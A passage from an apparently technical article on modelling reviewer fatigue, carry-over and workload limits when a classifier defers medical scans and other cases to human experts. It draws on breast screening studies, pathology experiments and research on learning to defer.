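To estimate these effects, a clinic needs to log each decision's reviewer, case, answer and time, and add the correct answer once it is known. The log may not show when sessions begin and end. In their study of English breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break, then repeated the analysis with limits from 10 minutes to eight hours. The recall rate at the start of a session was about 4.7% with the 20-minute limit and 5% with the eight-hour limit. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast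 screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers, used a one-hour limit.

With sessions defined, the clinic can fit a regression such as

log-odds of an error = reviewer + session + difficulty of the case + position + previous answer.

The reviewer term is a doctor's usual error rate. The session term is the shift shared across a session, and the more it varies between sessions, the higher the intraclass correlation ρ. The position term can be a curve. The last term measures carry-over, and the clinic should estimate it separately for diseased and healthy scans, because a reluctance to repeat "diseased" causes more misses on diseased scans and fewer false alarms on healthy ones.

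A common shortcut is to subtract each session's average error rate instead of modeling the session as a random shift, but this creates false carry-over. In a session of 20 scans with independent errors, any two deviations from the session's average have a correlation of −1/19, or about −0.05. That is as large as some of the real effects in the studies of judges and umpires.

The English model has terms for the specialist, the screening centre, the position in the session, the woman's age and whether she had attended before. It has no term for the individual session, so it does not estimate how much one specialist's performance varies from session to session.

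Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the terms of the regression separately. If the senior doctor gets the hardest scans, she will look worse than she is, so the clinic should assign scans to doctors at random. It should also assign scans to sessions at random and shuffle the order within each session. Repeating scans without telling the doctors also helps, if the same scan appears early in one session and late in another.

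If a doctor's error rate rises from 5% on the first scan of a session to 14.5% on the twentieth, the clinic would need about 40 shuffled sessions, or 800 checked answers, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise half as steep would take roughly four times as many sessions.

Logs from a working deferral system also don't show how reviewers would do on the cases they weren't given. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of fraud detection, where analysts may review only the 5% of purchases that are hardest for the model. The decision can also affect whether the correct answer is known, because nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent. The English study handled a similar problem by using a cancer registry to identify women whose cancer was found within three years of a clear result.

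### When hard cases always come last

Suppose the reviewer in the six-case example always reads her five cases in the same order, from the one the classifier finds easiest to the one it finds hardest. The log shows errors on 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% and 26% of cases in the five positions. She may be tiring, or she may find the later cases harder and be as fresh at the end as at the start. Both explanations fit the log perfectly, however many sessions it covers, but they have different consequences:

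| Plan | Total errors if she tires | Total errors if later cases are harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five to one reviewer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four to one reviewer, leaving the 0.22 case with the classifier | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Three to one reviewer, two to another | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A second reviewer prevents either about a quarter of the errors or none of them. We can't tell which from the log, because it shows only that fatigue and difficulty together add 0.04 per position. Adding the classifier's score to the regression as a measure of difficulty doesn't separate the two effects if each score always appears in the same position.

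Having some reviewers read the list backwards separates the effects of fatigue and difficulty. If difficulty raises errors by 0.03 per position and fatigue raises them by 0.01, errors rise by 0.04 per position in the usual order and fall by 0.02 in the reverse order. The average of the two slopes, 0.01, is the effect of fatigue, and half their difference, 0.03, is the effect of difficulty.

The English study could make this comparison because it used opposite reading orders. Backmann and colleagues' Norwegian data lacked this reversal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that radiologists there may have put difficult cases aside for later, which could have produced part of the pattern.

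Specialists also chose when to stop, so only those who read long sessions contribute to the late positions in a log. If those specialists are naturally quicker and recall fewer women, the average recall rate will fall with position even if no reader's behaviour changes during a session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, for several minimum lengths, and recalls still declined with position.

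### Sharing cases among several experts

When there are several reviewers, a deferral system optimized only for accuracy tends to overload the best one. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) prevent this in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* by setting lower and upper limits on the share of cases that each expert and the classifier receive.

The system learns a probability of assigning each case to each expert or to the classifier. During training, it first works out these probabilities without regard to workload, then changes them as little as possible to bring every average share of cases within its limits. In effect, it multiplies an overloaded expert's probability by the same factor on every case and rescales each case's probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a scan would go to doctor A with probability 0.6, to doctor B with 0.3 and to the classifier with 0.1. If A's factor is one half, the probabilities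 become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Doctor A keeps mainly the scans on which her advantage is largest.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the limits on images of colon tissue with three pathologists, who were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of images. The classifier decided about a quarter of the images in both versions:

| | First pathologist | Second pathologist | Third pathologist | Accuracy of the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
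| No limits on the pathologists' shares | 17% | 12% | 46% | 97.4% |
| Roughly equal shares | 26% | 23% | 26% | 96.4% |

Giving the pathologists equal shares of the images lowered accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. But the experiment used labels they had already given, so a heavier load could not make anyone less accurate. If reading 46% of the images lowered the third pathologist's accuracy on them by 2.3 points, the advantage of unequal shares would disappear. When only the first two pathologists took part and the classifier decided about half of the images, the advantage was 0.4 points, and a 1.4-point drop in the busier pathologist's accuracy would erase it. On microscope images of collagen, equal shares gave better results overall, because the experts who had been most accurate on the training images were less reliable on new ones.

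In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove that when each person or model must receive a fixed share of cases, the best rule subtracts a set amount from each one's expected accuracy on a case and assigns the case to whoever has the highest result. When cases arrive one by one, their algorithm replaces the set amount with a penalty that rises when someone has had more than their share.

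Suppose a doctor's target share is 10%. With the settings from the main experiments, right after she receives a scan she gets the next one only if she is at least 45 percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier. This required margin shrinks by 10 points with every scan the classifier decides. The method therefore spaces out her work, which might reduce fatigue, but the penalty depends on her quota rather than her condition, so it doesn't reset after a night's sleep. In the six-case example, the right penalty for the first of five cases would be 0.16, the error it adds to the other four.

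A limit on the long-run share of scans sent to a doctor also doesn't limit session length, since the doctor can receive 10% of a month's scans in two exhausting afternoons. A clinic worried about fatigue needs a limit per session. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of deferral change with the current state of the system, but that cost comes from limited review capacity, not fatigue.

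### When the same people label the training data

Many clinics have no independent source of correct diagnoses, so the doctors who will receive the deferred scans also label the training scans. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) calls this a closed pipeline. In a closed pipeline, a doctor's bad session can affect both the labels and the estimate of her accuracy.

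The doctor with good and bad sessions errs on 13% of scans on average. Suppose a classifier trained elsewhere errs on 10%, so it should get the scans. The clinic doesn't know these rates, so it has the doctor label a set of scans and then read them a second time as a test. It counts how often her second readings and the classifier's each differ from her labels.

| Compared with the doctor's labels | Disagreement | True error rate |
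| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 20.4% | 10% |
| Doctor, second reading in another session | 22.6% | 13% |
| Doctor, second reading in the same session | 17.5% | 13% |

Mistakes in the labels make both the doctor and the classifier look worse. If those mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the test, the better reader still scores higher, as in the first two rows. But if the doctor does both readings in one session, she disagrees with herself less often, and the clinic would wrongly conclude that she is better than the classifier. Even a second reading on another day will inflate her score if she misreads the same scans each time.

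Bias that most reviewers share is harder to remove. Keswani and colleagues consider experts who are always right about one group of people but right only half the time about another. If 75% of the experts are biased against group A and the rest against group B, a randomly chosen expert is right on 62.5% of cases from group A and 87.5% from group B. Keswani and colleagues prove that this gap does not shrink with training if the system treats its own decisions as the truth and gives more weight to experts who agree with them, because those decisions come mostly from the majority biased against group A.

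Their remedy is to start with outside information about what each expert is good at. A content moderation system might first send posts to people who write in the same dialect, or test everyone on a small set of posts with known labels. They tried this on 25,000 tweets in two dialects with 40 simulated experts, 30 of whom were better at one dialect. Committees of five random experts were right on 79% of tweets, with a gap of 21 percentage points between dialects. When the system started with two suitable experts for each dialect, its two versions were right on 82% and 83%, with gaps of 16 and 18 points. The gain in accuracy is small compared with the variation between runs.

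Outside information about dialect wouldn't correct a session shift, which can affect any expert on any kind of case. Having different people label each scan on different days would help more. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) combine several experts' labels with the classifier's predictions and discard scans whose combined label is too uncertain. This removes many isolated mistakes but not those that all the experts share.

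### When the simple sum is good enough

The simple sum often leads to the right choice even when its assumptions are false. In the six-case example, sending five cases to one reviewer is the best plan as long as each case adds less than 0.03 to her error on each later one. If each adds 0.005, the total is 0.65 instead of the 0.60 predicted by the simple sum, but the best plan under the richer model is still to send the same five cases.

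A richer model can also lead to worse decisions if the clinic estimates it badly. Suppose the clinic isn't sure whether the reviewer tires at the rate in the example or not at all. Keeping the fifth case from her prevents 0.04 errors if she tires and adds 0.12 if she doesn't, so the clinic should do it only if it is more than 75% sure that she tires. Splitting the five cases between two equally good reviewers requires much less confidence, because it prevents 0.24 errors if they tire and adds none if they don't.

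Splitting sessions can increase errors if reviewers get better as they go, as the English specialists did. At the study's fitted rates, dividing a session of 200 women into five of 40 would add about one recall, almost certainly a false alarm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists read for as long as they choose, without interruptions.

The trial that supplied their data tested a plan based on fatigue. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so if both tired, they would do worst on the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, had the second specialist read the batch backwards in half of the cases. This made no difference to the number of cancers found, presumably because detection was steady throughout a session. The result doesn't rule out differences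 between sessions, which reversing a batch would not affect.

Scarce data is the more common reason to keep the simple sum. A clinic with 100 checked answers from five sessions can barely estimate a doctor's average error, let alone a separate fatigue curve for her. It can still pool all its doctors' answers to estimate a single slope for position, and change the number of cases per session only if that slope is clearly steep enough to alter the choice. Shuffling the scans and recording their order takes little effort and keeps the log usable for a richer model later.
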